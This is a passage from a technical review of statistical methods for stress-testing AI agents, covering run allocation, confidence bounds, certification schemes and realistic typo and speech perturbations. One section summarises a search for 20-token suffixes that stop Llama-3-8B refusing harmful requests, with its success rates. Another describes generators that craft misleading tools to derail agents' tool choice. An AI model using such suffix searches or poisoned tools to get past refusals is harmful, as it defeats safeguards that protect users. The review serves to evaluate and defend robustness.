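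Rabanser and colleagues set the model's randomness to its minimum where the provider allows it, but this doesn't solve the problem. Miller considers true-or-false questions that a model answers with one token, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. At minimum randomness, the model gets every question above 50% right and every question below 50% wrong. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a stress test, a rewording that lowers the chance of the right answer from 52% to 48% would then turn certain success into certain failure. Miller advises against changing this setting to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting.

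### Ratios capped at 1

Noise also affects the robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues, which is the success rate under perturbation divided by the clean success rate, capped at 1. If perturbations don't affect an agent, chance still puts its uncapped ratio sometimes above 1 and sometimes below. The cap lowers only the ratios above 1, so it pulls the average down. For example, if the uncapped ratio is 0.9 half of the time and 1.1 the other half, its average is 1, but the capped average is 0.95.

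The bias is larger for weaker agents, because the same number of chance failures is a larger share of their successes. The table gives the approximate average of the capped ratio for agents that the perturbation does not affect. It assumes the same chance of success on every run, with 78 clean and 78 perturbed runs, the number that best fits several agents on Princeton's results website.

| Chance of success per run | Average capped ratio with no effect |
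|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.89 |

If agents improved from 20% to 90% success and perturbations had no effect on any of them, their average robustness score would still rise from about 0.89 to 0.98. So when the capped score improves over successive models, part of the gain could come from higher clean success. The bias shrinks if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, because its results then vary less between runs. Testers can avoid the bias by reporting the uncapped ratio, or the difference in success rates, with an interval.

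### Spending a fixed number of runs

A score over n tasks, M perturbations per task and K runs per perturbation has three sources of chance error. The tasks might be unusually easy or hard, the perturbations mild or severe, and the individual runs lucky or unlucky. If the tester draws tasks and perturbations at random, the variance of mean perturbed success is

V = σ_T²/n + σ_P²/(nM) + σ_R²/(nMK),

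where σ_T², σ_P² and σ_R² are the variances between tasks, between perturbations of the same task, and between runs of the same perturbed task. The standard error is √V. Only n divides all three terms, so adding tasks reduces every source of error.

Suppose the variances are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.09. Their sum, 0.22, is the total variance of a pass-or-fail result when the success rate is about 67%. The table compares four ways to allocate 300 runs.

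| Tasks | Perturbations per task | Runs per perturbation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 4 | 0.069 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0.037 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks with 12 perturbations each on every benchmark. The variance is then 0.10/25 + 0.03/300 + 0.09/300 = 0.0044, so the standard error is 0.066. Even an unlimited number of runs on those 25 tasks would lower it only to 0.063. Their scores therefore estimate performance on those 25 tasks much more precisely than performance on office work in general.

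Treating the 300 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.027 for every row, less than half of the correct value for 25 tasks. Miller found underestimates of similar size in real data. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions translated into several languages, for a total of 2,500. A translation is much like a perturbed version of the original question. Treating all 2,500 as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while a formula that groups the versions of each question gives 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

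Tasks with no previous results take a lot of work to build, so the tester may have to use a fixed set. Mahmud and colleagues show that with R perturbed runs on one task, and K runs per perturbation, the variance of the task's score is (Kσ_P² + σ_R²)/R, which is lowest when K = 1. With the variances above and R = 20, the standard error for that task is 7.7 points with 20 perturbations run once each and 10.2 points with five perturbations run four times each. Repeating a perturbation averages out only the agent's random variation between runs, whereas using a new one also averages out differences between perturbations. Repeats are worth running if the tester needs to know which perturbations break the agent.

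Fixed tasks also let the tester give more runs to the tasks where extra runs most improve the score's precision. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-controlling agents, has 42 tasks. In earlier trials, 23 of them had mixed results, so the study ran those on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. These 111 episodes gave a more stable overall score than three runs of every task, which take 126 episodes. The study averages the layouts within each task before averaging over tasks, so the repeated tasks don't count for more. The score is more precise only as a measure of performance on those 42 tasks.

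### Comparing clean and perturbed runs

A stress test mainly estimates a difference, and running the same tasks in both conditions makes that difference more precise. Miller shows that for two scores A and B on the same questions,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the same tasks are hard in both conditions, the covariance is positive and task difficulty largely cancels. The tasks still matter to the extent that the perturbation harms some more than others. If the true loss has a variance of 0.01 across tasks (a standard deviation of 10 points), the standard errors in the example change as follows.

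| Tasks | Perturbed runs per task | Clean runs per task | Standard error of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 0.066 |
| 25 | 12 | 12 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.028 |

When each task has only one clean run, most of the error comes from the clean score, and adding perturbations can't reduce that part of the error. With enough clean runs, 25 tasks give nearly as accurate an estimate as 100, but only if the loss is similar from task to task.

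In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, the largest average loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 tasks. Three of those tasks accounted for about two thirds of the loss, and the average loss on the other 23 was about 2.5 points. A different set of 26 tasks might have included no tasks like those three, or six of them.

Their design, with 20 clean and 20 perturbed runs of each task, makes it hard to prove that one particular task is fragile. Even if a task succeeds in every run, the 95% interval for the change in its success rate extends 16 points either side of zero, and a change must be at least roughly 25 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Of 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, 14 had an interval that excluded zero, but up to about 22 would be expected to even if no perturbation had any effect. By contrast, the average loss over all tasks was significant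 in six of 16 configurations, where chance would produce about one. The perturbations clearly had some effect, but the 14 combinations are an unreliable guide to which tasks were affected.

The same risk arises in ranking agents. Six agents allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of those comparisons may well look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single statistical model to all agents' results, treating the questions as a random sample, then corrects for the number of comparisons. A tester could analyse several severity levels in the same way.

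### How certain the fall in ReliabilityBench is

On Gupta's ReliabilityBench, the heaviest rewording lowered Gemini's successes from 155 to 141 out of 160 episodes (96.9% to 88.1%). If all the episodes were independent, the standard error of the 8.75-point fall would be

√(0.969 × 0.031/160 + 0.881 × 0.119/160) = 0.029,

and the 95% interval would run from 3.1 to 14.4 points. Newcombe's method, which works better for success rates near 100% and which Mahmud and colleagues use for single tasks, gives 3.0 to 14.9.

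But the 160 episodes come from only 20 tasks, eight per task. If an agent misreads a reworded task once, it will probably misread it again, so eight failures on one task carry much less information than failures on eight different tasks.

Gupta's tables give results by domain rather than by task, but we can calculate intervals for different ways the 14 lost successes might be spread across tasks. Suppose rewording caused failures in two tasks, in all eight episodes of one and six of the other, and left the other 18 tasks unchanged. Treating the tasks as the sample would then give an interval from −4.0 to 21.5 points, which includes zero. If 14 tasks each lost one episode, the interval would be 6.0 to 11.5 points. This is narrower than the interval from the simple calculation because every comparison is within the same task and the losses hardly vary between tasks.

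Concentrated losses seem more likely. In the runs without faults, the ReAct agent never failed a scheduling task, and Gupta traces failures on travel tasks to missing payment details, a problem that would recur on every run of an affected task. So the interval of 3.1 to 14.4 is probably too narrow for a claim about tasks in general.

The evidence is much stronger for those 20 tasks. If a task went from eight successes to none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70 to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but 20 constructed tasks can't support a claim about other companies' tasks. Gupta suggests that tight intervals for rare failures may require more than 10,000 episodes, but another 10,000 episodes on the same 20 tasks would barely narrow the interval for other companies' tasks.

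## Worst-case search and statistical guarantees

A confidence interval for a success rate describes how an agent does on average over random perturbations. A good average does not prove the much stronger claim that nothing within the budget can make the agent fail. The request to move booking 7QK2 has about 180,000 versions with one word replaced, and a tester could make three different claims about them.

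| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average: the agent succeeds on at least 99% of versions | A random sample of versions | Which versions fail |
| Search: a search found no version that fails | A program or person that looked for one | Whether a better search would find one |
| Worst case: no version fails | A check of every version, or a proof | Versions outside the budget |

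Suppose the agent fails on 18 of the 180,000 versions. It succeeds on 99.99% of them, but the worst-case claim is false. A random sample of 299 versions would include one of the 18 only about 3% of the time. A search might find one quickly, for instance by trying replacements only near the price limit. That would disprove the worst-case claim, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the agent fails on 18 versions or on 100,000. The noise texts that *AgentNoiseBench* tuned to harm o3 have the same limitation.

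Agents vary from run to run, so a worst-case claim about an agent has to be about its chance of success on each version. If that chance is 98% on every version, a search that runs 200 versions once each has a 98% chance of finding at least one failure, even though no version is harder than another. A tester therefore has to rerun any failure the search finds before attributing it to the wording.

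### What a search leaves open

A search may find no failures because it is a poor search. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much search quality matters, using an attack that is more aggressive than any test of ordinary variation. For each of 50 harmful requests, a program looked for 20 tokens that would stop Llama-3-8B from refusing when added to the request. A filter that blocks unnatural-looking text protected the model.

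With up to 100 steps per request, the search succeeded on 88.0% of requests. One feature of the program ensured that the model read exactly the tokens the search had tested. Without that feature, the search succeeded on only 9.3% of requests, so a tester would have reported that the model resisted about 90% of them. With up to 500 steps, the full search succeeded on 99.3%.

Randomness can also hide failures. When a defence randomly altered the input before the model read it, the full search failed to break 62% to 88% of requests, depending on the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues consider these figures far too optimistic, because 20 added tokens can change what a request means. They suggest that the randomness obstructs the search rather than removing the failures. An agent's run-to-run variation could obstruct a search for harmful rewordings in the same way.

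### The exact binomial bound

Random sampling can't support a worst-case claim, but it can put a firm limit on the average. Suppose a tester draws n perturbed tasks at random, runs each once and counts k successes. The exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 works backwards from this result:

1. Pick a possible true success rate p.
2. Calculate the chance that an agent with that rate would get k or more successes in n runs.
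3. If the chance is below 5%, rule out p as too low.
4. Repeat for other values of p. The lowest value that remains is the 95% lower bound.

In symbols, the lower bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from k to n.

With 19 successes in 20 runs, the lower bound on the success rate is about 78%, well below the observed 95%. If all n runs succeed, only one term of the sum remains, so pⁿ = 0.05 and the bound is 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes in ten runs give a bound of 74%, 59 in 59 give 95%, and 299 in 299 give 99%. With one failure, a bound of 99% requires 473 runs. The 95% confidence level describes the method, which produces a bound above the true rate in at most one test in twenty.

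An agent can miss such a target without being fragile. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance. A tester who wants good agents to pass most of the time therefore needs to do more runs and allow some failures.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on perturbed versions of the same task aren't. If the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench were a random sample, one successful run on each would support a lower bound of only 89% on the success rate.

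The number of runs must also be fixed in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 473 runs. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% then has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly certifying it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### A threshold that no result could reach

Too few runs can make a certificate impossible, whatever the results. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) tested programs that read synthetic patient notes and work out whether a diagnosis came before a treatment. These programs extract facts rather than act as agents, but the statistics are the same. For each of 30 notes, Andrew made 100 versions with one or two small edits, such as an abbreviation, a synonym or a scanning error.

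To earn a certificate, a note needed a lower bound of at least 0.99 for each of two properties: the program gives the same answer, and it relies on the same evidence. The total risk of error was 1%, split evenly between the two properties. Even with 100 successes out of 100, the bound is 0.005^(1/100), or 0.948, so no note could have passed, however stable the program was. Andrew calculates that the test needed 528 versions of each note.

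The reported certification rate of zero therefore can't show whether the program was robust. In a second experiment, with a language model, Andrew required a bound of 0.95 and allowed a total risk of 5%. A note could have passed with 72 versions and no failures, and 5 of 20 notes passed. But one changed answer in 100 would fail a note. If the model would give the same answer on 99% of all possible versions of a note, that note had only a 37% chance of passing on that property. A tester can avoid both problems by calculating beforehand the bound that a perfect result would give and the chance that a good system would pass.

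### LLMCert-T

LLMCert-T, by Yeon and colleagues, applies the same method to agents that choose tools from a large collection. Its declared generator adds new tools to the collection over ten rounds. In each round, the agent gets the same request and picks one tool. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. The main experiments ran 1,000 trials per condition. Each agent used one of four open-weight language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

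LLMCert-T reports a 95% confidence upper bound on a model's success rate. When the generator added tools that look credible but do the wrong job, Llama-3.1 8B succeeded in about 180 of 1,000 trials. This gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under this generator is no higher than 20%.

A low upper bound is strong evidence of weakness, but even an untested agent has an upper bound of 1, so a high upper bound is no evidence of safety. A company deciding whether to trust an agent needs the lower bound, which is about 0.16 for these 180 successes.

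The table gives the upper bounds for Llama-3.1 8B, whose success rate was 77% for a single choice from the unchanged collection.

| Added tools | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look credible but do the wrong job | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Near-duplicates that crowd out suitable tools | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Ask for more permissions than the user has | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Contain warnings that lead the agent to refuse | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
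| Do a related but different job | – | – | 0.75 |

The other three models also had bounds of about 0.20 in the two hardest conditions. The paper's introduction claims the added tools clearly lowered success in all five conditions, but its appendix reports almost no average gap for the warnings and no consistent gap for the related tools.

The figure of 0.20 exaggerates how often an agent picks the wrong tool for a single request. About half of the trials failed in the first round, and in each later round most of the remaining trials survived. Each trial repeats one request, so an agent that handles it well once will probably do so again. If the rounds were independent, a success rate of 0.20 over ten rounds would imply a rate of about 85% per round (0.20^(1/10)). That is higher than the 77% success rate without any added tools, which would mean that the added tools helped.

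Yeon and colleagues compare success over ten rounds with success on a single clean choice, so part of the gap comes from having to succeed ten times. A fair baseline would be success on all ten of ten clean choices for each request, like the baseline needed for worst-of-M success. That baseline would be 77% if the clean failures always fell on the same requests, but 7% if they were independent. The one-round results avoid this problem and still show a large drop, from 77% to at most 50%.

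Counting one wrong choice as a failure makes sense if that choice does lasting damage, such as exposing private data. An agent that can undo a wrong choice has a better chance of succeeding. The one-round bound rose from 0.50 to 0.57 with one retry, and to 0.70 with two retries and feedback from the failed calls.

The bound accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes by the language model that judged the choices. In an audit of 40 outcomes with the credible-looking tools, the model wrongly accepted one choice and wrongly rejected another. Yeon and colleagues adjust for the wrong acceptance, which lowers the bound to 0.18. Wrong rejections matter more because they can make an upper bound too low. Correcting for wrong rejections at the audited rate would add about 25 successes and raise the bound to about 0.23, which would not change the conclusion.

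### When the generator reacts to the agent

LLMCert-T gives its generator the agent's latest tool choice and instructs it to produce something more persuasive. In the first round, this is the agent's choice from the unchanged collection. To test how much this feedback matters, Yeon and colleagues gave two other generators the same number of attempts but no feedback. With credible-looking tools, the upper bounds were 0.37 and 0.43 without feedback, compared with 0.20 with it. With near-duplicates, which depend less on persuading the agent, the upper bounds without feedback were 0.24 and 0.27.

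They defend the feedback partly as efficient, since most tools drawn without it would never reach the agent's shortlist. But drawing harmful cases more often changes what the test measures. A tester can sample rare cases more heavily and still estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use by reducing the weight of those cases in proportion. A case that appears ten times as often in the test as in practice should count for a tenth each time. LLMCert-T has no such weights, and nobody knows how often each generated tool would appear in a real registry.

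Tool publishers get some feedback, because they can see which tools are popular and imitate them. But a publisher normally writes one description for many agents and requests, and doesn't revise it ten times in response to one agent handling one request. Yeon and colleagues came closer to this situation by developing tools against one model and then testing other models with the same tools. The upper bounds ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, so the weakness doesn't depend entirely on feedback from the model under test.

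These results make 0.20 a poor estimate of success in ordinary deployment. The limit on the number of tools affects the bound about as much as the feedback does. With one added tool per round instead of five, the bound for credible-looking tools was 0.39, and with ten it was 0.09. A tester who quotes the bound therefore has to show that the limit on tools is plausible for the deployment.

### Guarantees from random smoothing

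Random smoothing can turn sampling into a worst-case guarantee, but only by changing the system. Instead of running a model once on the input x, the smoothed system runs it on many randomly altered copies and averages the results:

g(x) = average of f(z) over random copies z of x.

Chen and colleagues apply this to a detector f that returns 1 if it considers a request harmful and 0 if it doesn't. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability β, independently of the others. Suppose somebody replaces d tokens of x to make x′. With probability βᵈ, the noise hides all the positions where x and x′ differ, so their altered copies look the same. In the worst case the detector gets every other copy of x′ wrong, and therefore

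g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which tokens changed, so the inequality covers every possible replacement of d tokens. It is also very hard to satisfy. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 for replacements anywhere in the request, so g(x) must exceed 0.99 to cover two replaced tokens and 0.999 to cover three.

To show that g(x) is that high, they drew a million altered copies of each request, or 50 million for 50 requests, and used the 99% Clopper–Pearson lower bound. The guarantee covered an average of about two replaced tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, and between one and two for three smaller models. With 10,000 copies per request instead of a million, the average guarantee over six setups with this kind of noise fell from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

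Even these small guarantees depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if it classifies about one in 22,000 copies as harmful. If the threshold were at least half of the copies, as in an ordinary majority vote, the guarantee would cover no replaced tokens. The 99% confidence also applies to each request separately, so across 50 independent requests the chance that at least one guarantee is wrong could be as high as 39%.

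In the flight example, a guarantee for even one replaced token would be undesirable, because it would also cover changing 80 dollars to 800. Such a guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens, which are common when people rephrase a request.

Running time is another obstacle for agents. If one agent run takes a minute, a million runs take almost two years on one machine. The 1,000 ten-round trials of LLMCert-T took about three and a half hours on four GPUs, because a trial stopped at the first wrong choice and each choice was a single call to a small model. An agent that books flights would also need a simulated airline in which to try a million damaged copies of a request before making one real booking, because it can't make a real booking for every copy and average the results.

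### Certifying ordinary prompt changes

For ordinary variation, a tester can aim for the weaker guarantee that a model succeeds on most random changes to a particular prompt. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes in layout and small text changes such as typing errors, look-alike characters and markup. Its models answer classification questions, and the first word of the answer decides the result.

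A language model scores each possible answer and is most likely to give the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. Random changes to a prompt shift the average margin and scatter individual margins around that average. Zhou and colleagues certify a prompt if its margin is large enough to absorb both the shift and the scatter.

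The simpler calculation uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. If V is the variance, at most a share φ of results lie further than √(V/φ) from the average. With φ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about 3.2. If the random changes lower the margin by 1 on average, a prompt with a margin of 5 can be certified because 1 + 3.2 is less than 5. The model then gives the correct answer on at least 90% of the changed versions.

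The team also tried to correct the average shift by training a small linear predictor to estimate it from the model's internal values, then subtracting the estimate from the scores. The table gives the share of prompts certified with Chebyshev's inequality and the accuracy it guarantees on new, altered prompts from the same source.

| Model and type of change | Certified prompts: before | After correction | Guaranteed accuracy: before | After correction |
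|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layout | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, layout | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, layout | 9.4% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 20.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 32.4% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

The correction helped in every case, but the guarantees remained far below the models' actual performance. Accuracy on altered versions of certified prompts was close to 100%, compared with the guaranteed 90%. The correction also lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts by 1% to 16% on average, depending on the model and the type of change.

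Counting successes directly is often simpler than the margin method. If a model correctly answers all 29 randomly altered versions of a prompt, the Clopper–Pearson bound supports a claim of at least 90% success with 95% confidence. This needs no access to the model's internal scores and also works for an agent's end-state check. The margin method, however, lets a team assess a new prompt without running altered versions of it, once the team has measured the effects of the random changes. That saving would be valuable for agents, whose runs are expensive, but the success of a long run doesn't depend on a single margin.

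### Checking every case in a small budget

When an input is small and structured, a program can prove a worst-case claim without sampling. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) checks whether an agent's action would still be permitted if the tool result behind it were slightly wrong. The error budget allows one wrong category, such as the source of a record, and a limited error in the record's numbers. The program tries every possible category and, for each one, tests the worst number the budget allows. In the paper's tests, a record had only 8 to 18 combinations of categories to check.

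In one example, an agent is about to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy permits scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The record might name the wrong source, and the score might be too low by up to 0.10.

| Error in the record | Highest possible score | Limit | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
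| Wrong source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Wrong score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

An action can be safe under either of two errors alone but unsafe when both occur, so a separate guarantee for each error doesn't guarantee safety under both. Similarly, an agent that has passed one test with reworded requests and another with renamed tool fields could still fail when a customer words a request oddly and a tool field has also been renamed. The tester has to sample or check combinations of these changes.

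When the written policy is simple enough for the program to check exactly, the program's approval proves that no failure exists within the budget. The proof covers the permission rule, not the language model. The program can stop a wrong approval and send the case to a person, but it can't make the agent propose the right action.

### Guarantees over long agent runs

The Clopper–Pearson bound suits long runs better than the other methods because the tester can count a whole run as one trial, however the steps within it depend on one another. The runs must still be independent, so each one needs a fresh database and, if the agent saves notes between tasks, a fresh memory. Otherwise an error the agent saves in one run can cause failures in the next.

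Combining guarantees for single steps is much less reliable. If each of 30 steps succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, the whole run succeeds at least about 74% of the time if the steps are independent, and possibly as little as 70% if they aren't. Both figures assume that the 99% holds in whatever situation the agent has reached. A tester who measured that rate only on clean conversations has no evidence about step 12 of a run in which the agent misread the date at step 2.

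Delattre and colleagues warn that the confidence level of a smoothing guarantee applies to one decision and doesn't hold over a long deployment. At 99.9% confidence per decision, for instance, up to ten guarantees in 10,000 could be wrong on average.

Random smoothing has a more basic problem with long runs. It requires the number of changed tokens to stay small, but a small change in the request can lead to an almost entirely different conversation. If 100 tokens changed, even noise that hid 90% of all tokens would hide all 100 in only about one of every 38,000 copies. The inequality would then guarantee nothing unless the agent succeeded on more than 99.997% of copies with 90% of the text hidden.

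Every guarantee also depends on the system and conditions the tester declared. When Yeon and colleagues added 1,000 harmless tools to a collection of 300, the upper bounds in the two hardest conditions fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 and from 0.22 to 0.19. Replacing the model is a bigger change. In the experiment with fixed tools, the bound for tools developed against Phi-4 was 0.33 on Gemma-3 4B and 0.55 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a company that switches models has to rerun the trials.

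## Choosing a realistic perturbation budget

An airline learns about its own agent only if it tests perturbations like those the agent will encounter. People use "realistic" to mean either that a perturbation could occur or that it occurs often. A customer could misspell every second word of the flight request, but very few will, so an airline that tests only such requests will expect far too many failures. Many customers leave out capital letters, but "change booking 7QK2 from 12 may to 14 may" is no harder to understand than the same request with capitals, so an airline that tests only missing capitals will learn almost nothing.

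A stress test should include only changes that could occur, and its score should weight each change by how often it occurs. These two decisions need separate evidence. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) allowed only typos that people make on a keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a letter. Its search then picked the typos that best steered the model towards refusing to answer. Any of those typos could occur, but the result doesn't show how often a real typist would make that particular set.

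### Grounds for a budget

Testers justify their budgets in five main ways.

| Ground | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rates measured in logs | Which changes occur, and how often | Covers only past users and past conditions |
| Simulation of the input channel | Which errors a keyboard or a speech recogniser can produce | The rates are only as good as the simulator's settings |
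| Limits on who can write where | Which parts of the input each party could change | Gives no frequencies |
| Human judgement | Whether a change looks natural | A natural-looking change can still be rare |
| Convention | Comparability with earlier studies | The level may match no real deployment |

A tester can answer both questions directly only by using logs to choose both the kinds and the amount of noise. *AgentNoiseBench* used its logs only to choose the kinds.

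Simulators can reproduce details of real typing errors that random edits miss. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates errors from each language's keyboard layout, since neighbouring keys differ between, for example, German and American keyboards. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) compares its simulated typist with people typing without correction, with manual correction, and with both manual correction and autocorrect. An agent receives only the errors that remain after correction, so a simulator that leaves out correction will produce too many.

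Asking who can write where is especially useful for agents because they read text from several parties. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) changed spelling and tone only in the parts of a prompt that a user could write, such as a support query, and tested changes to the company's template separately. Their score is 100 if no output improves or worsens in quality. Across 11 models, it averaged 94.3 when the same prompt ran twice, 85.5 after changes such as spelling and tone, and 76.3 after they reordered the template's sections or list items. An airline can't choose how its customers spell, but it can keep its template fixed and retest the agent after any edit. Yeon and colleagues' limit on added tools also applies to one party, the tool publishers.

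*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), for example, relies on human judgement. The researchers had a language model write phrases typical of learners of English, then edited them by hand to sound natural. Other budgets are set by convention. A round number such as the 20% fault rate in the test by Rabanser and colleagues is convenient for comparing agents, but an airline would still have to check it against its own server logs. Any limit on edit distance or embedding distance would likewise have to be checked against users' texts, because the number alone doesn't indicate how much those texts vary.

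### Typed and spoken requests

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) simulates speech and typing by altering written questions in 17 ways, 11 for speech and six for typing. Two of the speech changes produce a transcript of someone saying the question aloud, either in conversation or as in a prepared talk. Three imitate dictation software that rewrites the transcript, one deletes fillers such as "um", and five change a single feature of the written question. Five of the typing changes each imitate one kind of slip, and the sixth replaces letters at random for comparison. A small language model wrote the transcripts and most of the rewrites, and fixed rules made the other changes. The typing rules leave numbers unchanged so that the correct answer stays the same.

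Hu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks of school arithmetic, two of multiple-choice questions and one of programming problems. Each benchmark supplied 200 questions, except the programming one, which supplied 164. With five repetitions, the models gave about 550,000 answers. Each altered question was compared with its original. Even with the models' randomness at its minimum, scoring the same original question twice changed 7.5% of the results, which is the noise floor for single answers.

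The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy. The last column covers only the altered questions that a language model judged to have the same meaning as the originals.

| Change | Loss, all questions | Loss, same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript compressed into textbook form | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Transcript tightened, order kept (two rewriting models) | 7.0% and 8.1% | 5.5% and 6.4% |
| Fillers deleted from the conversational transcript | 7.6% | 6.7% |
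| Conversational transcript | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Prepared-talk transcript | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Fillers added to the written question | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Numbers written as words | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Words replaced by sound-alikes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Articles and prepositions dropped | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Letters replaced at random | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Neighbouring key hit instead | 5.0% | 4.6% |
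| Adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Neighbouring key hit as well | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Letter doubled | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Space missing | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Performance fell by an average of 9.7% in the six transcript conditions and 3.0% in the six typing conditions. Hu and colleagues conclude that speaking to a model hurts performance more than typing does. Much of the gap comes from the compressing rewrite, and only 73% of the compressed questions passed the check on meaning. Without that rewrite, the average drop for transcripts is 6.8%. Performance would fall by 4% to 7% for a speaker whose words reach the model unedited, so the harm depends heavily on the dictation software.

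The difference also depends on the task. On arithmetic and programming, accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower with the transcripts than with typing errors, and it was lower in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The multiple-choice sets showed no measurable gap. Memorised questions explain little of this, because the transcripts lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on the well-known arithmetic set GSM8K and by 7.1 points on a newly written set in the same style.

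Hu and colleagues read 20 arithmetic questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in the written version but incorrectly in the conversational one. The model made no arithmetic errors in any of them. In 11, it applied a fact to the wrong thing or left it out. For example, one question states that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and in the rambling version the model took 1,000 as the limit for two DVDs together. An agent could similarly apply the 80-dollar limit to the whole fare if the customer's sentence runs on. In five cases the model lost track of the final question, and in one it reasoned incorrectly. In the remaining three, the rewrite had changed the question's meaning, so the test was at fault.

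The most useful experiment for choosing a budget raised the share of mistyped words from 6% to 100%, using two models and three benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 30 to 40 points. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%. When 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. A budget for typing errors therefore has to state the share of words affected, the number of errors per word and the kind of error.

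In Hu and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic questions, reasoning before answering helped with typing errors but hardly at all with transcripts. It cut the loss caused by random letters from 7.3 points to zero and the loss caused by neighbouring keys from 6.8 to 1.8. The loss caused by the conversational transcript fell only from 6.4 to 5.5, and the loss caused by the compressed one rose from 27.0 to 33.5. This may be because the surrounding words show what a misspelled word should be but can't restore a relationship that a rewrite has removed. Hu and colleagues' explanation, that reasoning repairs a question as long as its original tokens survive, fits less well because replacing a letter usually breaks up the word's token.

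Removing fillers from the transcript didn't improve results either. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly found that rewriting real customer messages in a more polished style lowered a model's accuracy at identifying what the customers wanted by 1.9%.

Despite the title, Hu and colleagues tested no agent that uses tools or holds a conversation. They had a language model imitate speech, without audio or a speech recogniser, and they tested only small models. The losses in the table are therefore poor estimates for an airline's agent, and a stronger model may well tolerate errors in more than 12% of words. But if accuracy holds up to some level of errors and then drops, a tester will report that the agent is fragile if the budget is above that level and robust if it is below. Which result applies in practice depends on how many errors real requests contain.

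### How often people mistype

Published error levels differ widely. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that judge whether a text expresses social bias, treats errors in about 30% of words as closest to authentic text. It cites a study of university students' text messages in which roughly a quarter of the words departed from standard spelling. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) puts a typing error in every second word and calls this a stress test, not typical noise. At that level, models gave substantially the same response as they did to the clean text in only 50% to 76% of cases, compared with 82% to 96% with about three character edits per message.

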